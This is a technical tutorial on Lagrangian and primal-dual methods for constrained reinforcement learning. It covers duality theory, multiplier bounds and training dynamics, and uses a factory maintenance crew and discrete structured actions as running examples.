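# Lagrangian methods for constrained reinforcement learning, and their extension to discrete and structured actions

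## Constrained decision problems and structured actions

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximize reward while keeping one or more measured costs within fixed limits. The agent may be a delivery robot that must arrive quickly with few collisions, or a program that plans repairs within a budget. Lagrangian methods, which are widely used for these problems, penalize the agent for each unit of cost and adjust the size of the penalty as it learns. Researchers have tested them mostly on simulated robots that choose continuous forces. Scheduling, assignment and text generation require discrete choices, often many at once, which changes both the mathematics and the training.

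### A maintenance crew as a decision problem

For example, a crew might look after ten machines in a factory and choose one of four options for each machine every week: leave it alone, inspect it, repair it or replace it. The state s is what the crew knows when the week begins, such as the age and condition of each machine. The action a is the whole list of ten decisions. Some machines then wear or break by chance, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next week starts in state s′. The reward r(s, a) is the value of the week's output, less the losses from breakdowns. These form a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes those probabilities.

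In practice, maintenance crews seldom see wear directly. *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* (Andriotis and Papakonstantinou, 2020) therefore bases the policy's decisions on probabilities about each component's condition and updates them after every new observation.

The discounted return is the sum of weekly rewards r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + γ² r(s_2, a_2) + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 weeks away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. J_r(π) is the average return of policy π, and the value function V_r^π(s) is its average return when the process starts in state s. The action value Q_r^π(s, a) is the average return when the crew takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. The advantage of a is the difference A_r^π(s,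 a) = Q_r^π(s, a) − V_r^π(s). If the policy has a value of 500 from this week on, and a plan that replaces machine 3 now has an action value of 520, the plan's advantage is 20, and choosing it more often would improve the policy.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c(s, a), in this case the week's spending, and a cost limit d. Costs add up exactly as rewards do, to an expected cumulative cost J_c(π), and they have a value function and an advantage of their own. The problem is then to

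maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

A policy that meets the limit is called feasible. There may be several costs, each with its own limit, so the crew might face one limit on money and another on hours of lost production. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces this formulation to Eitan Altman's 1999 work, which also established that the best policy may have to randomise. Suppose the only sensible plans cost 1 or 2 units a week and the budget allows an average of 1.5. A crew that tosses a coin each week to choose between them can use the whole budget, while one that always follows the same plan either overspends or leaves money unspent.

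Discounting affects the units of the limit. With γ = 0.99, steady spending of 3 units a week adds up to 3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300, so d = 300 corresponds to an allowance of about 3 a week, although early spending counts more than late spending. Some experiments check safety against undiscounted cost instead. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, defines the constraint with discounted costs but classifies a trained policy as safe when its undiscounted cost per episode (one run from start to finish) averages below 25.

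### Why set a limit instead of a penalty

A designer could replace the limit with a fixed penalty subtracted from the reward, so that the agent maximises r(s, a) − w c(s, a) for some weight w. The crew would then, roughly, do a repair whenever its expected benefit exceeds w times its price. In a plant full of new machines, few repairs meet this condition and much of the budget stays unspent, while in a plant with old machines many do and the same w leads to an overspend. Even though the budget is known from the start, the w that matches it depends on how many repairs are worthwhile, which designers usually find out by training a policy and checking what it does.

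Collision penalties raise the same difficulty. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) observe in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* that when a robot learns to reach a target among obstacles, low penalties can lead to reckless movement and high ones can discourage exploration. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the argument for deep learning in general: a penalty coefficient sets the trade-off between the objective and the constraint, but does not directly set the level the constraint reaches. Testing each coefficient takes a full training run. In one of their examples, from outside reinforcement learning, it took seven runs to find a coefficient that removed about half of a neural network's parameters, as required.

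Finding suitable weights gets harder as requirements are added. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a goal in a simulated arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, and staying off forbidden terrain and not running out of energy, each 99% of the time. They tried seven weights per requirement. With only the marker requirement, every weight produced a policy that met it. With two requirements, only two of 49 training runs produced a policy that met both and still did well at the main task. With all three, none of 343 runs did. A finer grid might have found a few such policies, but it would have required even more runs.

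A fixed weight on the cost that works on an easy task may fail on a harder version of it. In the experiments of Tomilin and colleagues, a baseline that subtracts the cost from the reward stayed under the cost limit in 88% of tasks at the easiest level but only 25% at the hardest. A basic Lagrangian method stayed under the limit in 88% and 100%, but did not reach high rewards. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000. In every environment, the weight was to be chosen to cut violations as far as possible without clearly lowering the return. This led to a weight of 0.3 in one environment and 1 in another, while in a third no tested weight met the criterion.

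A limit has the same units as the quantity it limits, so a designer can take it directly from the budget and an auditor can later check whether it was met. Choosing the limit can still be hard. Roy and colleagues cite earlier work on simulated robots in which experimenters first had to train without constraints to learn what range of costs was normal. They instead assign a cost of 1 whenever a given behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, so the limit is the share of steps on which that behaviour is allowed, such as at most 1% of steps on forbidden terrain. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a penalty may suit a soft preference better, and that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it on new data.

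### Average, every run, every step

"Stay within the budget" can mean at least three things, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) formalizes each. The CMDP limit J_c(π) ≤ d bounds the expected cumulative cost, so a low-cost run may offset a high-cost one. A stricter constraint requires each run's total cost, Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t), to stay at or below d with probability 1. A per-step constraint requires c(s_t, a_t) ≤ d_t at every step t, again with probability 1. The crew would face a per-step constraint if it could never take more than three machines out of service in the same week.

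A policy that meets a limit on average damage can still exceed that limit in many individual runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a process that has two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, while going right stops both. Under a limit of c on expected damage, the optimal policy in the example goes left with probability c / (1 + c) each time. For c = 5, that probability is 5/6 and the damage averages exactly 5. In the resulting distribution, however, one run in six does no damage, about one in three does more than 5, and about 13% do more than 10. A policy that goes left five times and then right earns the same average reward and never exceeds 5. Both policies meet the limit on expected damage, so setting only that limit does not ensure that the designer gets the second policy.

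When a budget must hold on every run, Andriotis and Papakonstantinou add the money spent so far to the state, so that the policy can take account of what is left. They handle limits on expected risk with Lagrangian methods instead. A budget that applies to each decision step separately does not require tracking past spending, because the full allowance is available again at every step.

Designers may also limit a probability, for instance by requiring that at most 1% of runs ever enter an unsafe state. A limit on expected cost can guarantee this, because the probability of ever entering the state is at most the expected number of steps spent there. Wachi and colleagues set out this inequality. A policy that holds the expected number to 0.01 therefore meets the 1% requirement, but a policy can also meet the requirement with a much higher expected number. If 1% of runs enter the state and each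 of them stays for 50 steps, the expected number is 0.5. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats the two formulations as related but not equivalent.

Per-step constraints matter most where a single violation does lasting harm. Kushwaha and colleagues give torque limits in robot joints, dose limits in medicine and pressure limits in chemical plants as examples, and note that many algorithms rely on an external mechanism to enforce these limits, such as a filter that blocks forbidden actions. However, Tomilin and colleagues report that constraints on expected cumulative cost are the most common in practical work. This is partly because they are convenient. The cost has the same additive form as the reward, so the two can be combined into a single sum, which Lagrangian methods rely on.

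### How large a discrete action can get

For a robot arm, an action is a handful of continuous numbers. Discrete actions vary much more in form, and the number of possible actions ranges from a few to far more than any computer could list.

| Kind of action | Example | Number of possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Short list | A robot on a grid moves up, down, left or right | 4 |
| Several simultaneous choices | One of four options for each of ten machines | 4^10 = 1,048,576 |
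| Subset | Five of fifty sites to inspect today | 2,118,760 |
| Assignment | Ten jobs to ten technicians, one job each | 10! = 3,628,800 |
| Sequence of tokens | A reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 10^470 |
| Hybrid action | Ten generators, each on or off, with a power level for each that runs | 2^10 = 1,024 on/off patterns, each with a continuum of levels |

A neural network that picks from a short list computes one score per action and turns the scores into probabilities. Akkerman, Luy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Dynamic Neighborhood Construction for Structured Large Discrete Action Spaces* that standard algorithms fail on very large lists because they need one output per action. The maintenance crew's ten machines, with four options each, give 4^10 = 1,048,576 joint actions. If the layer before the output has 256 units, the output layer needs about 268 million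 weights. Scoring each machine's options separately takes only 10 × 4 = 40 scores and 10,240 weights. Adding an eleventh machine would quadruple the number of joint actions but require only four more scores under this approach.

Andriotis and Papakonstantinou reduce computation by having their policy draw the decision for each part of the system independently, given the state. This makes the policy less flexible. Suppose the best plan is to repair exactly one of two machines each week, choosing each half the time. Two independent draws at 50% would repair both machines in a quarter of the weeks and neither in another quarter.

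Subsets and assignments make this worse because their parts share limited resources. A technician cannot do two jobs at once, and five inspections must fit into the same working day, so parts that look sensible individually may not form a permissible action together. Such a shared limit is called a linking constraint.

When a language model generates text, the designer can choose what counts as an action. The model writes a reply token by token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Each token can be an action chosen from a list of 50,000, with the text so far as the state, or the whole reply can be a single action. Harmfulness is typically a property of the whole reply, so it is hard to attribute to any one token. Wachi and colleagues include fine-tuning language models, with its trade-off between helpfulness and harm, among the emerging uses of safe reinforcement learning.

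The generators in the table come from the power industry. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) includes a generator scheduling task in its suite of nine planning and scheduling problems. The agent decides which generators run and how much each produces, subject to limits on how fast output may change and how soon a generator may switch again. Ready-made tests for hybrid actions have been scarce. *Continuous-Discrete Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Control in Robotics* (2020) validated its method partly on continuous robot benchmarks in which some or all of the actions had been made discrete.

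How hard a set of actions is to learn depends on how the actions relate to each other as well as on how many there are. An order for 10 units of stock has nearly the same effect as an order for 11, so an agent that tries one learns something about the other, whereas neighbouring items in a film catalogue may have nothing in common. Akkerman and colleagues reserve the word "structured" for sets with a regular grid like that of the stock orders, though the term usually covers any action made of several discrete parts. By exploiting the grid, they handled sets of up to 10^73 actions, and they report that earlier methods stopped at a few million.

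Most safe-reinforcement-learning benchmarks have used continuous robot control, largely because their builders add cost signals to existing physics simulators, which take continuous forces as input. Tomilin and colleagues describe and follow this practice. Ramanujam and colleagues built their suite because these benchmarks rarely contain the mixed discrete and continuous decisions of real operations. Because of this gap, much less has been published about Lagrangian methods on the actions in the table than on robots.

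## How a multiplier turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one

Suppose the factory's manager stops enforcing the maintenance budget. Instead, the manager charges the crew λ units of reward for every unit of cost above the limit d and credits it λ for every unit below. The crew's expected total is then

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

This is the Lagrangian of the constrained problem, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. At λ = 2, spending 10 over the budget lowers the total by 20, and spending 10 under it raises the total by 20.

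For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant that no policy can change. The other two terms are both expected discounted sums, so they merge into one:

J_r(π) − λJ_c(π) = E[Σ γ^t (r(s_t, a_t) − λc(s_t, a_t))].

Maximising the Lagrangian over policies is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc, and any algorithm for unconstrained problems applies to it unchanged. Advantages combine in the same way. If replacing machine 3 has a reward advantage of 20 and a cost advantage of 15, its combined advantage is 5 at λ = 1 and −10 at λ = 2, so training makes the replacement more common at λ = 1 and rarer at λ = 2. With several costs, each has its own multiplier and the combined reward is r − λ_1c_1 − λ_2c_2 − ….

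*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) points out that subtracting a fixed penalty w c from the reward amounts to solving this same problem with λ = w. In the Lagrangian approach, however, λ is an unknown determined by the limit d.

### The dual function

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ ≥ 0 to make the Lagrangian as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can drive the Lagrangian towards minus infinity by raising λ. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves J_r(π). Maximising over policies against this opponent is therefore equivalent to the original constrained problem.

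The dual problem reverses the order, so that λ comes first and the policy responds. The dual function is the best total the policy can then reach:

D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

Weak duality is the fact that D(λ) is never below the reward of a feasible policy. The proof takes two lines:

If π is feasible and λ ≥ 0, then λ(J_c(π) − d) ≤ 0, so J_r(π) ≤ L(π, λ).

D(λ) is the maximum of L over all policies, so L(π, λ) ≤ D(λ).

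Every value of the dual function is therefore an upper bound on what the crew can earn within its budget. If D(2) = 540 and the crew has a feasible policy that earns 530, that policy is at most 10 short of the best feasible one. The bound is reliable only if 540 is the true maximum of the Lagrangian at λ = 2. A learning algorithm that stops at a suboptimal policy underestimates D(λ), and its estimate may be lower than what the crew can earn.

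For any policy π, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ with slope d − J_c(π). The dual function D(λ) is the maximum of these lines at each λ, so it is convex however complicated the environment is. It also has only one variable per constraint, while the policy may have millions of parameters. Where one policy is best at λ, the slope of D is d minus that policy's cost. If that cost exceeds d, the slope is negative and raising λ lowers D. Where several policies with different costs tie for best, D has a kink and no single slope. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removes this difficulty by adding a bonus for randomness.

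### A risky action and a safe action

In a simple example, the agent acts once, choosing between a risky action with reward 1 and cost 1 and a safe action with reward 0 and cost 0. Expected cost can be at most d = 0.4. A policy is a number p, the probability of choosing the risky action, and its expected reward and expected cost both equal p. The best feasible policy therefore chooses the risky action 40% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.4.

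The Lagrangian is

L(p, λ) = p − λ(p − 0.4) = (1 − λ)p + 0.4λ.

When λ is below 1, each unit of p still adds to the total, so the best response is p = 1 and the total is 1 − 0.6λ. When λ is above 1, the best response is p = 0 and the total is 0.4λ. Together these give

D(λ) = max(0, 1 − λ) + 0.4λ.

| λ | Best response | Expected cost | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always risky | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | Always risky | 1 | 0.7 |
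| 1 | Any mixture | 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | Always safe | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Always safe | 0 | 0.8 |

The slope of the dual function is −0.6 to the left of λ = 1 and 0.4 to the right, so its minimum is 0.4 at λ = 1. This equals the reward of the best feasible policy, so the duality gap is zero. The two actions tie at λ = 1, so the multiplier gives the right value but does not identify the 40% policy.

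### Why the gap is zero

The usual theorem guaranteeing a zero duality gap requires a concave objective and a convex feasible set. Neither condition holds in general for constrained reinforcement learning. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves this with a small constrained process in which both conditions fail.

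The objective is not always concave in the policy, as an example with two doors shows. An agent earns 1 if it opens both doors in turn, and the run ends with a reward of 0 if it leaves either shut. Ignoring discounting, a policy that always opens doors earns 1 and one that never does earns 0. The policy halfway between them opens each door with probability 1/2, so it opens both a quarter of the time and earns 0.25 on average. If the objective were concave, this policy would earn at least 0.5.

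The problem comes from averaging the probabilities of actions rather than the frequencies of events. The first policy opens both doors in every run, and the second leaves the first door shut and never reaches the next. If we average their frequencies, the agent opens the first door in half the runs, opens the second in half, and never reaches the second door and leaves it shut. A policy that opens the first door with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 1 produces these frequencies and earns 0.5, the average of the two rewards.

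The occupancy measure is the general form of these frequencies. It is a table with one entry for each state and action,

x_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

and its entries add up to 1. Reward and cost are linear in the table:

J_r(π) = Σ x_π(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ), and J_c(π) = Σ x_π(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ).

The entries must also be consistent with how the process moves. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, then for every state

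Σ_a x(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′, a′} P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′).

The left side is the discounted frequency of being in s, and the right side adds up the ways of getting there, either by starting in s or by moving into it. Any non-negative table x that satisfies these equations is produced by a policy, given by π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_{a′} x(s, a′). *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a short proof, which also shows that the agent gains nothing by remembering the past, because a policy that depends only on the current state can reproduce the frequencies of any other policy.

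Linear equations and inequalities define a convex set of values for x, and each cost adds one more linear inequality. The reward is also linear in x, so the constrained problem is a linear program. For finite states and actions, the duality gap is therefore zero by linear programming theory, an approach that Eitan Altman's 1999 book develops. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman also found no gap for total-cost problems under suitable conditions.

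Solving the linear program directly is practical only for small problems. If each of the crew's ten machines has five possible conditions, there are 5^10 states and 4^10 joint actions, so the table has about 10^13 entries. Reinforcement learning searches over policies instead, but the duality gap is still zero because the table exists.

Paternain and colleagues also prove the result for continuous states and actions, by studying how the best reward, v(d), changes with the limit d. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two limits, d_1 and d_2, gives a policy that satisfies the limit (d_1 + d_2)/2 and has reward (v(d_1) + v(d_2))/2. The same argument works for any other weighting, so v is concave.

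A concave curve lies on or below a straight line that touches it at d. If λ* is the slope of that line, then v(d′) ≤ v(d) + λ*(d′ − d) for every other limit d′. A policy π with cost J_c(π) = d′ earns at most v(d′), which gives

J_r(π) − λ*(J_c(π) − d) ≤ v(d).

This holds for every policy, so D(λ*) ≤ v(d). Weak duality gives the opposite inequality, so D(λ*) = v(d). The slope λ* cannot be negative because a looser limit never lowers the best reward.

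### What the argument assumes

The theorem of Paternain and colleagues requires bounded rewards and costs, as well as strict feasibility, meaning that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit. Without strict feasibility, the touching line may be vertical, with no finite slope. In finite problems, feasibility alone is enough for a zero gap, and *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) relies on this. But without strict feasibility, the multiplier may have no upper bound. If the limit in the risky-and-safe example were d = 0, the dual function would be max(0, 1 − λ), and every λ ≥ 1 would minimise it.

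The averaging step requires randomised policies, and policy classes that cannot average in this way may have a duality gap well above zero. A single occupancy measure can describe both reward and cost only if they share a discount factor. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a theorem of Eugene Feinberg that when a problem has many constraints with different discount factors, even checking whether any policy meets them can be NP-hard.

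A zero duality gap also requires fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers an agent that must do well under the worst transition probabilities in a given range, and gives an example with a positive gap. The gap in this example disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. The worst case can differ from policy to policy, so the values are no longer linear in a single table of frequencies.

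Even when all these assumptions hold, the best policy can depend on where runs start. An unconstrained process has a policy that is best from every starting state, but a constrained one may not. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with a left and a right state. Moving from left to right earns 1 but lowers a second score by 1. Starting on the right raises that score by 1, and its average across runs must not be negative. If 60% of runs start on the left, the best policy moves right from there with probability 2/3. If 80% do, the probability falls to 1/4, because fewer runs start on the right to offset the reductions. A policy and multiplier tuned for one mix of starting states may therefore be wrong for another.

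### How large the multiplier can be

Let π* be the best feasible policy and λ* a multiplier that minimises the dual function. With a zero gap,

J_r(π*) = D(λ*) ≥ J_r(π*) − λ*(J_c(π*) − d) ≥ J_r(π*).

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too, and λ*(J_c(π*) − d) = 0. This condition, called complementary slackness, means that either the best policy's cost equals the limit d or the multiplier is zero. In the risky-and-safe example, λ* = 1 and the cost is exactly the limit, 0.4. If the limit were 1.2, even always taking the risk would satisfy it, and λ* would be 0.

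Strict feasibility gives an upper bound. Suppose a known policy π̄ has a cost at least ξ below the limit, where ξ > 0 is the slack. Then

J_r(π*) = D(λ*) ≥ J_r(π̄) − λ*(J_c(π̄) − d) ≥ J_r(π̄) + λ*ξ,

and rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (J_r(π*) − J_r(π̄)) / ξ.

The always-safe policy earns 0 and has a slack of 0.4, so the bound in the example is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, which is exactly λ*. In general the best reward is unknown, but the range of possible total rewards can replace the difference between the best reward and the safe policy's reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the bound becomes 1 / ((1 − γ)ξ). At γ = 0.99, λ* is at most 5 if the slack is 20, and at most 200 if the slack is 0.5. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scales the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, which reduces the bound to 1/ξ.

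Ding and colleagues consider strict feasibility a mild requirement because designers usually know of some cautious policy. For instance, a crew that leaves every machine alone spends nothing. But a robot's designer may not know how few collisions are achievable, and then cannot calculate the bound before training.

An algorithm can use the bound to restrict its search for λ to a finite interval. Ding and colleagues make the interval twice as long as the bound requires so that they can limit how much a policy overspends. Because v is concave, overspending by z can raise the reward by at most λ*z. If the penalty is C per unit of overspend, and C is at least 2λ*, then the net loss from overspending by z is at least (C − λ*)z, which is at least Cz/2. A policy whose reward shortfall plus penalty is at most δ can therefore overspend by at most 2δ/C.

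### The multiplier as a price

The multiplier λ* is the slope of v, so it measures how much reward an extra unit of allowed cost would bring. In the example, v(d) = d up to d = 1 and stays at 1 after that. Raising the limit from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.1 to the best reward, which matches λ* = 1. Once the limit reaches 1, raising it further adds nothing.

If the crew's multiplier is 0.8, adding 10 units to the discounted budget raises the reward by at most 8 units, and removing 10 lowers it by at least 8. The relationship between budget and reward may not be linear, so 0.8 is exact only for small changes. If output and spending are in the same currency, the manager should not enlarge this budget, because each extra unit would return at most 0.8. A multiplier of 3 would be a reason to ask for more money.

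*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) uses the multiplier to bound the reward lost to an approximation. The agent cannot see the true state, much as the crew cannot see wear, and bases its decisions on a fixed number of recent observations and actions. Leaving out older ones distorts the estimated cost slightly, which has the same effect as moving the limit. Multiplying a bound on this distortion by a bound on λ* gives the most reward that can be lost by moving the limit. If old information fades at a steady rate, as the paper assumes, the distortion shrinks geometrically as the agent uses more past steps.

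### What a neural network adds to the gap

The zero-gap theorem covers all randomised policies, whereas a neural network with parameters θ can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues suppose that for every policy π the network has a policy π_θ with

Σ_a |π(a | s) − π_θ(a | s)| ≤ ε in every state s.

Small errors in each decision also change which states the agent reaches later. Even so, the occupancy measures of the two policies differ by at most ε / (1 − γ) in total. Let B_r and B_c be the largest absolute values of the reward and cost per step, and D_θ the lowest value of the dual function when only the network's policies are available. The bound then has the form

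J_r(π*) − (B_r + λ_ε B_c) ε / (1 − γ) ≤ D_θ ≤ J_r(π*),

where λ_ε is the multiplier for a limit that is tighter by B_c ε / (1 − γ). The factor ε / (1 − γ) is correct if J_r, J_c and d are multiplied by 1 − γ, which turns them into averages per step. For plain discounted sums, the same steps give ε / (1 − γ)², because the published proof drops a factor of 1 / (1 − γ) when it converts frequencies back into returns.

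To guarantee that it stays within the limit despite its errors, the network can imitate the best policy for the slightly tighter limit. The two terms in the bracket arise because tightening the limit lowers the reward by at most λ_ε B_c ε / (1 − γ), and imperfect imitation lowers it by at most another B_r ε / (1 − γ). If no policy can meet the tighter limit, λ_ε is infinite and the bound is uninformative.

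Paternain and colleagues conclude that using a parametrised policy loses almost nothing, but this depends on ε being much smaller than 1 − γ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, an error of ε = 0.01 allows a loss of 1 per step, the entire range of the reward. With ε = 0.0001, costs also between 0 and 1 and λ_ε = 1, the possible loss falls to 0.02. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies the same bound to risk-averse problems and adds an assumption to ensure that unrestricted policies have no gap.

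Paternain and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid by one of two bridges and required it to avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. The duality gap effectively vanished when they computed the best response to each multiplier exactly, and shrank more slowly when they took a single learning step instead. They then merged neighbouring grid cells so that the policy had to treat them alike, and the gap grew as the merging became coarser. With very coarse merging, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

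They also concede that most networks in use do not meet their condition, since for continuous actions they often output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. The condition is easier to meet when the actions form a short discrete list. Ding and colleagues note that a softmax, which turns one score per action into probabilities, can approximate any randomised policy as closely as required when each state has its own scores. With large structured actions, scoring every joint action separately is infeasible, and the size of ε depends on how the policy builds the action from its parts.

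## Training the policy and the multiplier together

To minimise the dual function exactly, an algorithm would have to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem for every λ it tried. A primal-dual method improves the policy a little at the current λ, measures the policy's cost and then corrects λ. Kushwaha and colleagues derive the correction from the slope of the dual function, which is d minus the cost of the best policy at λ. A downhill step of size η, using the current policy's cost in place of the best policy's, gives

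λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)).

Overspending therefore raises the price and underspending lowers it.

### One iteration

The crew first follows its current policy for a batch of episodes and records each week's state, action, reward and cost. The average discounted cost of these episodes estimates J_c(π).

Two neural networks, called critics, predict the value functions V_r and V_c. The simplest estimate of a reward advantage compares one step with the critic's prediction:

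A_r ≈ r + γV_r(s′) − V_r(s).

If a week's output is worth 25 and the critic predicts 500 both before and after it, the estimated reward advantage is 25 + 0.99 × 500 − 500 = 20. The cost advantage A_c comes from the same formula with c and V_c. A single critic could predict the penalised reward r − λc, but its predictions would become outdated whenever λ changed, whereas the predictions of separate reward and cost critics depend only on the policy.

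The policy update then makes actions with a positive A_r − λA_c more likely and the others rarer. When λ is large, this quantity is large too, and so is the change in the policy. Roy and colleagues found that a constraint requiring behaviour that takes long to discover can push its multiplier high enough to destabilise learning. Many implementations therefore use

(A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ),

in which the weights on reward and cost, 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), add up to 1. Roy and colleagues obtain their weights from a softmax, which reduces to this formula when there is one constraint. The division changes the size of the step but not which policy is best. It has no effect if the code afterwards rescales the combined advantages to a standard spread.

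In pseudocode, the whole loop is:

```
initialise policy π, critics V_r and V_c, and multiplier λ ≥ 0
repeat:
    run π for a batch of episodes
    J_c ← average discounted cost per episode
    for each recorded step (s, a, r, c, s′):
        A_r ← r + γ V_r(s′) − V_r(s)
        A_c ← c + γ V_c(s′) − V_c(s)
        A   ← (A_r − λ A_c) / (1 + λ)
    update π: raise π(a | s) where A > 0, lower it where A < 0
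    fit V_r to the observed returns and V_c to the observed costs
    λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d))
```

Suppose the crew's limit is d = 300, with η = 0.005 and a starting λ of 0.5. Replacing machine 3 again has a reward advantage of 20 and a cost advantage of 15. For simplicity, we hold both advantages fixed.

| Iteration | λ | Measured cost | A_r − λA_c | Divided by 1 + λ | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
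| 1 | 0.5 | 420 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 380 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 290 | −2.5 | −1.0 | 1.45 |

In the first two iterations, the crew overspends, but the update makes the replacement more likely because λ is too low. By the third iteration, the crew is under budget, but the update makes the replacement less likely. The multiplier adjusts only after the cost has changed, and this delay causes the oscillations covered in the next section.

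The right η depends on the units of cost. If the crew records spending in units ten times smaller, every cost becomes ten times larger and the correct λ becomes ten times smaller, so η must fall by a factor of 100.

### Why the multiplier must move slowly

The formula for the slope of the dual function requires the cost of the best policy at the current λ. If λ changes before the policy has adapted, the measured cost partly reflects earlier values of λ. Vivek Borkar's 2005 actor-critic algorithm (an actor is a policy trained with the help of a critic) addresses this by updating the policy faster than λ, so that λ is almost constant while the policy learns and the policy can be treated as already adapted when λ changes. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) describes the algorithm as a primal-dual method with different timescales.

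Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the conditions on the step sizes. Let α_k be the policy's step size at iteration k and η_k the multiplier's. Then

Σ α_k = Σ η_k = ∞, Σ (α_k² + η_k²) < ∞, and η_k / α_k → 0.

The infinite sums allow the policy and the multiplier to move any distance from their starting points, and the finite sum of squares lets sampling noise average out. The last condition makes the multiplier change more slowly than the policy. For example, α_k = 1/k^0.6 and η_k = 1/k satisfy all three conditions, and by iteration 100,000 the multiplier's step size is 1% of the policy's.

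Under these conditions and some technical assumptions, Tessler and colleagues prove that training converges to a policy that small changes cannot improve, though it may be far from the best policy. To prove that this policy is feasible, they also assume that every local minimum of the cost meets the limit.

In their experiments, the multiplier's learning rate was 40 times smaller than the policy's on a grid task and 600 times smaller on simulated robots. These ratios are not a direct comparison of speeds, because λ and the network's parameters have different units. On the robots, the rate for λ was also multiplied by 1 − 10^−9 after each update. This reduces it by only about 0.1% over a million updates, so the rate was effectively constant, and the theorem does not cover constant rates.

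### Starting too low or too high

If λ starts at 0, the agent first learns to maximise reward and ignores cost. This is reasonable if early policies are harmless, for instance because an untrained robot barely moves, but the agent can still violate the constraint later. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a four-legged robot with a primal-dual method, rewarding it for running in a wide circle and requiring it to stay within a narrower region. The robot roughly met the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than λ could adjust.

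They also tried starting at λ = 1,000 on simpler tasks. The agent met its limit but sometimes earned much less reward. Lowering such a high multiplier is slow because costs are never negative, so λ can fall by at most ηd per update. For the maintenance crew that is 0.005 × 300 = 1.5, so λ would take at least 666 updates to fall from 1,000 to 1.5, even if the crew spent nothing. With d = 0, λ could never fall. A high start would not have reliably protected the running robot either, since λ could have fallen before the robot learned to run.

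### What the main algorithms change

Reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), the algorithm of Tessler and colleagues, uses a single critic trained on the penalised reward. Its main addition is support for limits that are not discounted sums, such as a limit on a robot's average torque. A critic cannot learn such a quantity from one step to the next, so RCPO trains the policy and critic on a discounted substitute and updates λ from the true quantity, measured over whole episodes. This works only if reducing the substitute also leads the policy to meet the true limit.

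In the grid task, a rover chose among four discrete moves to reach a goal, and shorter routes passed more rocks. With limits of 1% and 50% on the probability of a crash, RCPO learned faster and varied less than a primal-dual method that estimated the Lagrangian from whole episodes.

On six simulated robots with a torque limit of 25%, RCPO's final average torque ranged from 15.2% to 26.7% and was slightly above the limit on three of them. Tessler and colleagues report that, on most of the robots, RCPO outperformed the fixed penalties that met the limit. The two-legged walker was an exception. Without any penalty, it averaged 24.6% torque and a reward of 3,364, so the limit should have reduced the reward only slightly. With RCPO, its reward was only 592 at 25.2% torque, which suggests that the training process caused most of the loss.

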